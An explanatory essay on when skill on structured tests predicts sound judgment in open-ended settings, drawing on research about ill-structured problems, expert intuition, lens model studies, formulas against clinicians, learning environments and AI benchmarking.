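# When does skill on structured tests predict sound judgment in open-ended settings?

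## What does it mean for a test score to predict judgment?

Psychologists, employers and AI developers use tests to estimate how well a person or system will perform outside the test. Most tests consist of structured tasks, which have a stated goal, known permitted moves and an agreed way to tell whether an answer is right. Much important work is open-ended, or ill-structured, which means that the goal, the relevant information or the criterion for success is partly unspecified. This work calls for sound judgment, which means making choices and estimates that are reliably good given what the person or system could have known at the time, even if some turn out badly. Researchers have long asked how well high scores on structured tasks predict sound judgment in human experts, and they now ask the same about AI systems.

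Exam questions supply relevant facts that people may leave out when they ask for help. An exam might describe a 62-year-old woman with diabetes who has had nausea, sweating and an aching jaw for two hours, and ask which of five tests a doctor should order first. The answer is an electrocardiogram, because the symptoms fit a heart attack. The same woman might instead call an advice line from home, say that last night's fish has upset her stomach, and ask what she can take for it. She doesn't mention her jaw, which she blames on a tooth, or her diabetes, which she has had for so long that she no longer thinks of it as an illness. Her husband has dementia, and she doesn't want to leave him alone.

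The adviser needs the same medical knowledge as the exam candidate, but before applying it must do work that the question writer did for the candidate. The woman asked about a stomach remedy, so the adviser has to identify the problem, decide which symptoms to ask about, and judge how much weight to give her wish to stay with her husband. Each further question makes the diagnosis more certain but delays treatment if she is having a heart attack, so the adviser must also know when to stop asking and send an ambulance.

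### Structured and ill-structured problems

The standard account of the difference comes from an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought a formal definition impossible and listed six marks instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
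2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. The solver can represent the moves from one state to the next, both the legal ones and any others worth considering.
4. Whatever the solver can learn about the problem fits into that representation.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
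6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The exam question comes close to meeting every criterion on the list. Simon's example of a problem that falls far short was designing a house. An architect starts with no definite test of a good design and no way to list the possible designs, which could use anything from marble to camel's hides. Drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. Simon noted that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though he surely did not design them to.

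Simon's main claim, however, was that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Even in chess, which seems highly structured, players cannot compute the best move, so they rely on rough evaluations, and each reply from the opponent changes the problem. He called chess well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, and said the same of architecture. An architect works on one definite task at a time, such as designing a heating system that must keep the house at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Meanwhile, a process of recognition retrieves new requirements and options from memory, which change the problem. Since programs of his day could already do a little of both the problem solving and the retrieval, Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need some unknown kind of process to handle ill-structured problems.

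His paper also contains the best reasons for caution about test scores. He wrote that problems in the world become well structured "only in the process of being prepared for the problem solvers", and he granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into this preparation. He also described how, when people work on a problem piece by piece, the solution to one part can undo another, and they overlook any requirement that nothing brings to mind. For example, an adviser may know that jaw pain can be a symptom of a heart attack and still not think to ask about it. So even if the same mental processes serve both kinds of problem, a test can measure how well people solve a prepared problem without measuring whether they would notice what matters in an unprepared one.

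David Jonassen, a researcher in instructional design, put more weight on the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems. On his account, ill-structured problems have several solutions, and it is uncertain which concepts, rules and principles a solver needs. He proposed a separate model of how learners solve each kind, and he dismissed puzzles as irrelevant to both school learning and everyday practice. Reed (2015), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, disagreed about puzzles. Reed, who had once worked with Simon, reviewed four decades of research on puzzles, classroom problems and design. He agreed with Simon about the problem-solving processes, but added that they work differently as problems become less structured. For example, recalling an analogous problem often helps with a puzzle, but people who saw sample toys before designing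 a new one produced toys like the samples, even when told not to. When searching for a solution, puzzle solvers mostly go down wrong paths and abandon them having gained little, while the three expert designers in one study kept returning to earlier parts of their work and building on them.

This dispute about how people think does not settle whether those who do well on structured problems also do well on ill-structured ones. Researchers can find that out only by scoring the same people on both, which requires a way to score judgment.

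### Four ways to score a judgment

In an interview with UBS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman treated judgment as a form of measurement in which a person assigns a value on a scale, such as a probability or a size, under uncertainty that no instrument removes. One can check a ruler reading, but each of the four common checks on a judgment misses some errors.

The most natural way to assess someone's judgment is to see how their decisions turn out. This works well over many similar cases, because luck tends to even out, but it can mislead badly in a single case. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8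 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found larger gaps, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when it turned out well.

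Baron and Hershey accepted that outcomes can help in judging decisions. If the decision-maker knew things that the evaluator does not, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Evaluators can also learn something about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. Open-ended work seldom involves such a series, and its results may take years to arrive.

An examiner who cannot wait to see how a judgment turns out can instead check whether it matches what experts would say. But experts can share a mistake, and this method then marks down anyone who sees what they missed. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed expert panels' forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

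Consistency can be measured without knowing outcomes or consulting experts. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, call it a "silver standard", for use when nobody can check a judgment against the facts. In one study they describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The researchers could not find out what had happened to the patients, but they could compare each doctor's two estimates for the repeated cases. The estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62 percent of the repeats and more than 20 points apart in 13 percent. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this kind of scatter "noise", whether it occurs within one judge or between two. Large scatter shows error, since two very different estimates for the same patient cannot both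 be accurate. Small scatter does not show accuracy, because a doctor who says 30 percent for everyone is perfectly consistent. Mellers and colleagues therefore pair consistency with discrimination, the ability to give different answers to different cases. Passing both tests still does not establish accuracy, since a doctor who based every estimate on the patient's shoe size would pass them too.

The remaining check is the quality of the reasoning, and its strictest form is coherence, or agreement with logic and the laws of probability. One question Mellers and colleagues used concerns a patient with an 80 percent chance of an invented disease, globoma, and a 20 percent chance of having one of two others. Each disease has its own treatment, and the doctor will treat whichever is most likely. A scan is always positive for one of the rarer diseases, always negative for the other, and positive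 half the time for globoma. Respondents must decide whether the doctor should order the scan. Even if the whole 20 percent belongs to the disease that always gives a positive scan, the chance that the patient has globoma and a positive scan is 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for the other disease and a positive scan. Globoma is therefore still twice as likely after a positive result. By the same arithmetic, a negative scan cannot change the treatment either, so the scan is useless.

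Correct arithmetic does not help if the 80 percent it starts from is wrong. Most studies that Mellers and colleagues cite found only weak links between coherence and accuracy. Reading someone's reasoning also does not stop a grader from being influenced by the outcome. Baron and Hershey told their students to rate the quality of the thinking, but the students still gave lower marks when the patient died.

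A deeper difficulty is that people often disagree about what a good result would be. Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that nobody can describe a problem of social policy definitively, and that a diverse society has no undisputed public good against which to check a solution. Reed illustrates their argument with street crime, which one person may see as a symptom of moral decay and another as a symptom of too little opportunity. These two people would look for different signs of success. The phone call poses the same difficulty on a small scale. If the ambulance comes and the woman's heart turns out to be healthy, but her husband has wandered off in the meantime, reasonable people could disagree about whether the adviser made a good decision.

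### Correlation and predictive validity

To find out whether a test predicts judgment, researchers have to choose a criterion, which is the real-world performance the test should predict. Predictive validity is how closely test scores are related to later performance on that criterion. It is usually expressed as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 (performance falls in a straight line as scores rise) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (performance rises in a straight line as scores rise).

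Suppose that five doctors take a written exam and then spend a year on the advice line, where reviewers check ten calls from each.

| Doctor | Exam score | Calls handled well, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 7 |
| B | 70 | 6 |
| C | 80 | 5 |
| D | 90 | 9 |
| E | 100 | 8 |

The averages are 80 for the exam and 7 for the calls. For each doctor, we multiply the distance from the average exam score by the distance from the average number of calls. Doctor B is 10 below on the exam and 1 below on the calls, which gives 10. The five products add up to 50. To put that total on a scale from −1 to 1, we square the distances in each column and add them up, which gives 1,000 for the exam and 10 for the calls. The square root of 1,000 × 10 is 100, so r is 50 divided by 100, or 0.5.

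A correlation of 0.5 is useful but leaves plenty of room for error. The five doctors form ten pairs, and in six of them the doctor with the higher exam score also handled more calls well; guessing would be right for five on average. Squaring r gives 0.25, the share of the variation in the criterion that a straight-line prediction from the test accounts for. Five doctors are far too few for the correlation to be reliable.

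A larger sample would not remove two limits of the correlation. First, r shows whether doctors with higher exam scores tend to handle more calls well, but not whether any doctor handles enough of them well. If every doctor had handled three fewer calls well, r would still be 0.5, but the advice line would be dangerous. Second, r is only as useful as the criterion for marking the calls. If the reviewers marked calls by how the patients fared, r would partly reflect luck, whereas if they marked calls against the views of senior doctors, r would show how well the exam predicts agreement with senior doctors.

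### How developers test AI systems

An AI evaluation, like an exam, has a set of tasks, a rule that turns answers into scores, and a grader that applies the rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A program can grade a number or a piece of code, while a person or another AI model usually grades free text, often using a list of points that a good answer should contain. These methods have the same weaknesses as the four checks, because running code to see whether it works is scoring by outcome, and grading against a list that specialists drew up is scoring by agreement with experts.

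A score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions with fixed answers, depends on many choices about how the test is run and graded. According to an unofficial web summary of Anthropic's test results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent by reasoning alone and 64.7 percent with tools such as web search. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found answers online. Confirmed cases were counted as wrong.

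The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refuses some questions for safety reasons. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the model ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. A further question is construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the ability its name suggests.

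AI systems now do very well on structured tests of this kind, and they have improved fast. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it described the model as the state of the art on nearly every benchmark the company had tried, from software engineering to scientific research. Newer models have since overtaken it. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model got 8 percent of the questions right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 74.2 percent for Fable 5.2 with tools.

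## Which domains have regularities that a judge can learn?

A test can predict who will judge well only in a domain where some people judge better than others. If nothing investors can observe today helps predict which shares will rise tomorrow, careful and careless investors will pick winners equally often, and no exam could predict who will do better. Psychologists long disagreed about how many professions are like this. Some repeatedly found experienced professionals who did no better than a simple formula, while others found experts who immediately saw what a beginner would miss.

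Daniel Kahneman was sceptical of expert intuition, while Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, admired it. They spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed most of the time.

### How a sceptic and an admirer came to agree

In 1955 Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive validity, but he felt just as sure that he understood each new case. He later called such unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

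In his early research, Klein studied fire crew commanders, who have no time to list and weigh their options. Most thought of only one course of action, although he and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they were facing, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only if they could not easily fix the first. This worked because they had spent more than a decade learning how flames spread and what a house looks like before it collapses.

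The two camps also used different standards. Klein's colleagues usually counted people as experts if their peers regarded them as the best. Kahneman's colleagues preferred to compare professionals with a formula that made the best possible use of the same information. A psychiatrist can do better than a trainee and worse than a formula, so both camps could be right about the same person.

### Intuition as recognition

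Kahneman and Klein based their joint answer on Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue, or piece of observable information, calls up something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A small child recognizes a dog this way without being able to explain how. Chess masters can recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. As Larrick and Feiler recount in *Expertise in Decision Making* (2015), masters who glance at a position from a real game remember it better than novices do, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly.

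If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions, and without both it can be right only by luck. First, the domain must have regularities, meaning stable relations between observable cues and what happens next. Second, the judge must have had a chance to learn those relations through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect babies who were developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how they knew, but by questioning them about particular babies, researchers identified a range of cues the nurses had learned to recognise. Some of these cues had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became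 the basis of a training programme.

Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein say long-range political forecasts fail this condition too, citing Philip Tetlock's studies of experts. Fire commanders normally meet both conditions, but they would fail the second in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports. The physics of fire is the same there, but they have had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice, as did a physician who kept correctly predicting typhoid because his unwashed hands were spreading it.

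A domain can be regular even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards and the betting help them judge which bets are favourable, and players who learn to spot those bets win more over time. Kahneman and Klein describe both poker and warfare as highly regular and highly uncertain. Frequent failures by the best practitioners therefore do not show that a domain lacks regularity, which depends on whether some choices reliably improve the odds.

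Judges' confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and flimsy evidence can fit together very well. People asked to guess the university grades of Julie, who could read fluently at four, tend to choose an average about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. This guess comes to mind as readily as a nurse's skilled judgment that a baby is ill, and people can't tell the two apart by how they feel. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore the feeling of confidence and examine the domain and the judge's history of learning it.

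Both conditions come in degrees, so two people can accept them and still disagree about cases in the middle. When McKinsey Quarterly interviewed Klein and Kahneman together, Klein conceded that acquisitions and other strategic business decisions are not highly regular, but he thought they had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then check them. Kahneman was wary of intuition about anything an expert had not dealt with many times.

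### Professions with and without real expertise

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau had already explained much of the dispute by pointing out that decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, whereas cognitive scientists mostly studied experts in stable subjects, such as physics. His review of the evidence on both groups found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

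Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
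| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Because these features tend to occur together, the table does not show which of them matter most. Some may result from expertise as much as they cause it, since a field that understands its problems can build decision aids for them. Fire commanders also show that experts can do well when conditions change by the minute.

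Several features in the left-hand column also make it easier to write a test. An examiner needs repeatable tasks and an objective way to mark them, and both are more common in domains where expertise is real. So the link between test scores and judgment is easiest to study in the domains where it is most likely to be strong.

However, too much structure may hide expertise. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* tested whether experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least on very structured or very unstructured ones. On a moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices did, and judged more accurately. Their lead would probably shrink if the telling information were already picked out, because they would have nothing left to choose.

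Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they think most professions have it. Auditors who are good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a firm, may do much less well with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. The two conditions suggest why. Auditors examine receivables routinely and can check them against later payments. Fraud is uncommon and deliberately hidden, so an auditor may see few confirmed cases in a career and never learn of the ones he or she missed.

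An exam on receivables might therefore rank auditors correctly for one part of their job without measuring their skill at another. Neither the auditors nor their clients can easily tell where the skill stops. Kahneman thought this helped to explain overconfidence, because professionals transfer the confidence they have earned on one task to another. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may feel equally sure that its shares are cheap. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes, typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area.

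### Measuring regularity

Researchers can measure regularity when they have many cases with known outcomes. The usual method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured the judge as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. Suppose a personnel officer reads 100 applications and predicts how well each applicant will do in the job. Researchers record the cues in each application, such as test scores and years of experience, along with the officer's predictions and the applicants' later performance. They then use the cues to fit two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add the results. One formula estimates the applicants' performance, and the other estimates the officer's predictions.

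The lens model equation relates the officer's accuracy to these formulas:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

All five terms are correlations:

- **r**, or achievement, is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the applicants' performance.
- **Re** is the correlation between the applicants' performance and the formula that predicts it. It measures how regular the domain is, as far as those cues go.
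- **Rs** is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the formula that imitates the officer. It measures how consistently the officer applies a rule.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well the officer's way of weighting the cues matches the way they really relate to performance.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the officer picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

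Suppose a skilled officer has a G of 0.95 and an Rs of 0.8, and C is 0, so the second half of the equation disappears. In a regular domain with an Re of 0.8, the officer's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61. If Re is 0.3, the same officer's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.23. Squaring these correlations shows that the officer's predictions account for 37 percent of the variation in performance in the first domain and 5 percent in the second. Even a flawless judge, with G and Rs both equal to 1, would reach an accuracy of only 0.8 in the first domain and 0.3 in the second.

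A low ceiling also narrows the differences between judges' scores. Someone with half the skill of the flawless judge would trail by 0.4 in the regular domain (0.4 against 0.8) but by only 0.15 in the irregular one (0.15 against 0.3). Over a small number of cases, luck could easily hide a gap of 0.15, and a test that measured skill perfectly would then seem to predict very little.

The ceiling applies only to the cues that the researchers recorded. If C were 0.5 instead of 0, the skilled officer's accuracy in the irregular domain would rise from 0.23 to 0.51, above the ceiling of 0.3. A low Re can therefore mean that the domain is irregular or that the researchers recorded the wrong cues. A study of infections in newborns that used only the signs listed in textbooks at the time might have made the nurses' domain look far less regular than it was.

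### What the lens model studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined the results of 78 papers, which covered 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 covered 249 tasks from 86 papers and reached the same main conclusions. In the 2007 version, achievement averaged 0.55, G 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C 0.05. On average, judges lost about as much accuracy to the limits of the domain (Re) as to inconsistency (Rs) or to poor weighting of the cues (G).

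These averages probably overstate how well people judge in the wider world. Karelaia and Hogarth had to leave out studies that did not record outcomes, so work with no agreed measure of success is missing. About four-fifths of the tasks came from laboratories, where people often worked with only two or three cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews of this literature did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies, which may have distorted their estimates of how much results vary between studies.

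Overall, experts' judgments were no more accurate than novices', and their G was lower (0.68 compared with 0.83), but the comparison is unfair because the experts faced less predictable tasks. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this, experts weighted the cues about as well as novices and applied their rules more consistently. C was also higher in the experts' tasks (0.17 compared with 0.03), which suggests that they were using information the researchers had not recorded.

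Structured tests usually supply the cues for a judgment. In tasks with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.46 when researchers supplied the cue values and 0.62 when judges had to work them out themselves. These were different tasks, so the gap may have other causes. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment that avoids this problem by presenting the same kind of material, skin conditions, in different formats. Some physicians saw a photograph, some read an accurate list of everything visible in it, and some read the list before seeing the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not a photograph followed, apparently because they already had a good routine for finding what mattered. A written test that lists the symptoms could therefore overstate how well trainees would do in a clinic and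 understate how well specialists would do.

### Experts against formulas

The sceptics' best evidence came from a different comparison, between experts and formulas predicting the same outcomes. In an early example from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

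When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), there were about 20 such studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, after correcting a study that Meehl had first scored in the experts' favour. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63, the clinician was clearly better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

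In most of the studies, the clinicians had the advantage of seeing all the information the formula used and more. Their experience and training made little difference to how their predictions compared with the formula's. The eight studies in which the clinicians did better had nothing obvious in common, so they do not show a kind of prediction in which people excel.

Formulas have an advantage over human judges partly because they always give the same answer to the same case. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers, then tested both on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. In the lens model, replacing a judge with such a formula raises consistency (Rs) to 1, which lifts the skilled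 officer's accuracy in the regular domain from 0.61 to 0.76. The formula loses whatever C contributed, but in Karelaia and Hogarth's data the gain from consistency was larger on average. Formulas of judges reached an accuracy of about 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

By the equation, consistency adds more accuracy where Re is high, and Karelaia and Hogarth found the same, so consistency alone does not explain why formulas should do especially well in irregular domains. Kahneman and Klein argue that irregular domains also make the judges worse. People readily find strong cues if they have enough practice and good feedback, but they have trouble detecting weak cues and using them consistently. Statistical analysis of many past cases can find weak cues, and the resulting formula applies them the same way every time. Suppose the officer's G and Rs both fall to 0.6 in the domain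 where Re is 0.3. Accuracy then drops to 0.11, while a formula fitted to enough past outcomes could approach 0.3. That formula would be nearly three times as accurate as the officer, though still usually wrong about individuals.

The lens model studies support only part of this explanation. Across all the tasks, judges were about as consistent, and weighted cues about as well, in irregular domains as in regular ones. But in the 45 field tasks with the necessary data, judges were less consistent in less regular domains (a correlation of 0.52 between consistency and regularity), which suggests that irregularity does make judges less consistent outside the laboratory. The evidence that they also weighted cues less well in those domains was too weak to rule out chance.

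### The naturalistic school's objections

Researchers in Klein's tradition, known as naturalistic decision making, distrust studies that compare experts with formulas, and they object when people cite the results as proof that experts are incompetent. Kahneman and Klein both accept this objection, noting that no study found clinicians missing an obvious, highly reliable cue that the formula used. In their view, the results show that people do worse than formulas in irregular domains, which doesn't rule out great skill elsewhere. They add that formulas also do better in extremely regular domains, such as running an airport's automatic trains, where people fail only because their attention lapses.

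Another objection is that professionals deal with unique individuals, while a formula describes only groups. Grove and Meehl answer with a patient who is considering a risky operation and asks how often it works and how many people die. A surgeon who replied that percentages were irrelevant because the patient was unique would not reassure anyone. They also reject the compromise of using both a formula and professional judgment, because the two can disagree and a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant.

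The naturalistic school's most serious objection is that someone has to choose the outcome, list the cues and collect similar cases before anybody can build a formula. Kahneman and Klein agree that the conditions for doing this well are strict. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein made a related point about checklists, which tell people what to do if some condition holds. He argued that in a confusing situation, people need expertise to recognise whether the condition holds. Kahneman replied that people need checklists most in irregular situations. He said a checklist would not rule out mistakes there but might keep people from being overconfident.

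Grove and Meehl answer that experts can supply the cues and let a formula combine them. A 1941 study used a 30-item scale, made up mostly of clinical judgments, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52 percent for the psychiatric staff. This is a good reason to let a formula combine an expert's observations, but a formula can't use observations that nobody makes. For example, a formula might estimate the risk of a heart attack better than the adviser on the phone, but someone would still have to ask the woman about her jaw.

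## What kind of feedback teaches sound judgment, and do AI systems get it?

Long experience in a regular domain can still teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who believed he could detect typhoid early from the look of the tongue. He felt each patient's tongue before giving his diagnosis, and his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. He got plenty of feedback, and all of it supported his method because his predictions kept coming true.

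The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce what he called wicked learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In kind learning environments, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it to the judgments that led to it.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and his co-authors explained the difference by comparing the setting where people learn something with the one where they apply it. In their example, a personnel manager learns from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance, then uses the scores to choose among new applicants. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

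| How past cases compare with new ones | What happens to the manager | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| They leave out cases that matter now | The firm never hired low scorers, so nobody knows how they would have done | Wicked |
| They include cases that no longer occur | The best graduates stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice | Wicked |
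| They overlap, but something has altered the past cases | The people hired had excellent mentors, who improved their performance | Wicked |
| They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which have nothing to do with performance | Wicked |

The physician had altered his own cases. His conclusions were true of patients he had touched, but he thought they described patients before he examined them.

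A kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to predict than some wicked ones, but more experience helps with random error and may not help with a systematic mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they learned. A manager who sees a thousand more high scorers learns nothing about low scorers. People usually assume that the two settings match, and even those who know that some cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them.

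Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that "wicked" and "ill-structured" describe separate properties of a domain. Its best evidence is a passage about emergency physicians from Hogarth's 2001 book. Diseases have regular symptoms, but emergency patients soon go home or move to another ward, so the physicians rarely learn how their treatment turned out. Investors face an ill-structured problem, but they can make their feedback less wicked by writing down the reasons for each decision and reviewing them when the results arrive. On this view, people can learn good judgment in open-ended work, but someone often has to seek out the feedback.

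### Selective feedback

Missing cases and altered cases often occur together, and the combination can make someone with no skill look like an expert. Hogarth and his colleague Hillel Einhorn wrote about this problem in 1978. Suppose 100 people apply to a firm, and half of them would succeed anywhere. A recruiter who can't tell which half is which hires 10, so about 5 of them would have succeeded anyway. The firm then trains its new staff so well that 8 of the 10 succeed, and the recruiter sees 8 good choices out of 10.

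The recruiter never sees how the other 90 would have done. About 45 of them would have succeeded without help. The same training would have raised that number to 72, which is also 80 percent, so the firm would have done just as well by choosing people at random.

Even a recruiter who chose worse than chance would see encouraging results, because the training rescued 3 of the 5 people who would otherwise have failed. If prejudice led a recruiter to hire only 3 people who would have succeeded anywhere, the same training would rescue about 4 of the other 7, so 7 of the 10 hires would succeed.

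Another ten years of hiring would make the recruiter more confident without providing any evidence of skill. Finding out how the rejected applicants did elsewhere could mislead the recruiter further. Only half of them would succeed without the firm's training, and the recruiter might credit good judgment for the gap between their 50 percent success rate and the 80 percent rate among hires. To measure the recruiter's skill, the firm would have to hire some applicants at random and train them too.

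Selective feedback can also preserve overly pessimistic judgments. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of managers who abandon a new process because its first results are bad, and so never find out whether it would have worked.

### Why forecasters know how sure to be

Weather forecasters learn in a kind environment. They find out the next day whether it rained, and their forecasts don't affect the weather. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, quoting the book *Risk Intelligence*, compares one study of forecasters with another of doctors. When the forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained almost 90 percent of the time, but when the doctors gave a 90 percent chance of pneumonia, only about 15 percent of the patients had it. The forecasters were well calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched how often they were right.

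Estimates that are far too high can still contain useful information. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of a much older study, looked at physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded to differences in how informative each symptom was and seemed to take proper account of how common the disease was. Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, reports that physicians also acted on their estimates, ordering more X-rays for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. However, the probability at which they began to treat a patient as ill varied widely among physicians.

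Such physicians could score well on an exam that asked which of two patients was more likely to have pneumonia, despite the error in their probabilities. The feedback they get may explain why they could rank patients by risk but not estimate the risk accurately. If a doctor treats a cough as pneumonia and the patient gets better, the recovery does not show that the diagnosis was right. Doctors can also treat patients for years without putting a number on their confidence. Forecasters, by contrast, typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities, according to a 1981 research review excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023).

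Feedback is probably not the whole explanation. A doctor who thinks missing a case of pneumonia is worse than wrongly suspecting one has a reason to estimate its probability on the high side, while a forecaster may have no similar reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

### What AI systems learn from

Developers train language models in stages, each with different feedback. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, and the training process adjusts it according to how much probability it gave to what came next. This feedback is immediate and accurately reflects what somebody wrote, but the text may be false, and often the writer did not know how things would turn out. A model can learn how consultants argue for mergers from a report recommending one, but the merger's outcome may be recorded only in another document, or not at all.

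The text covers an enormous range of subjects, which seems to matter a great deal. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained largely on fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text. He said models began to generalise when developers trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet.

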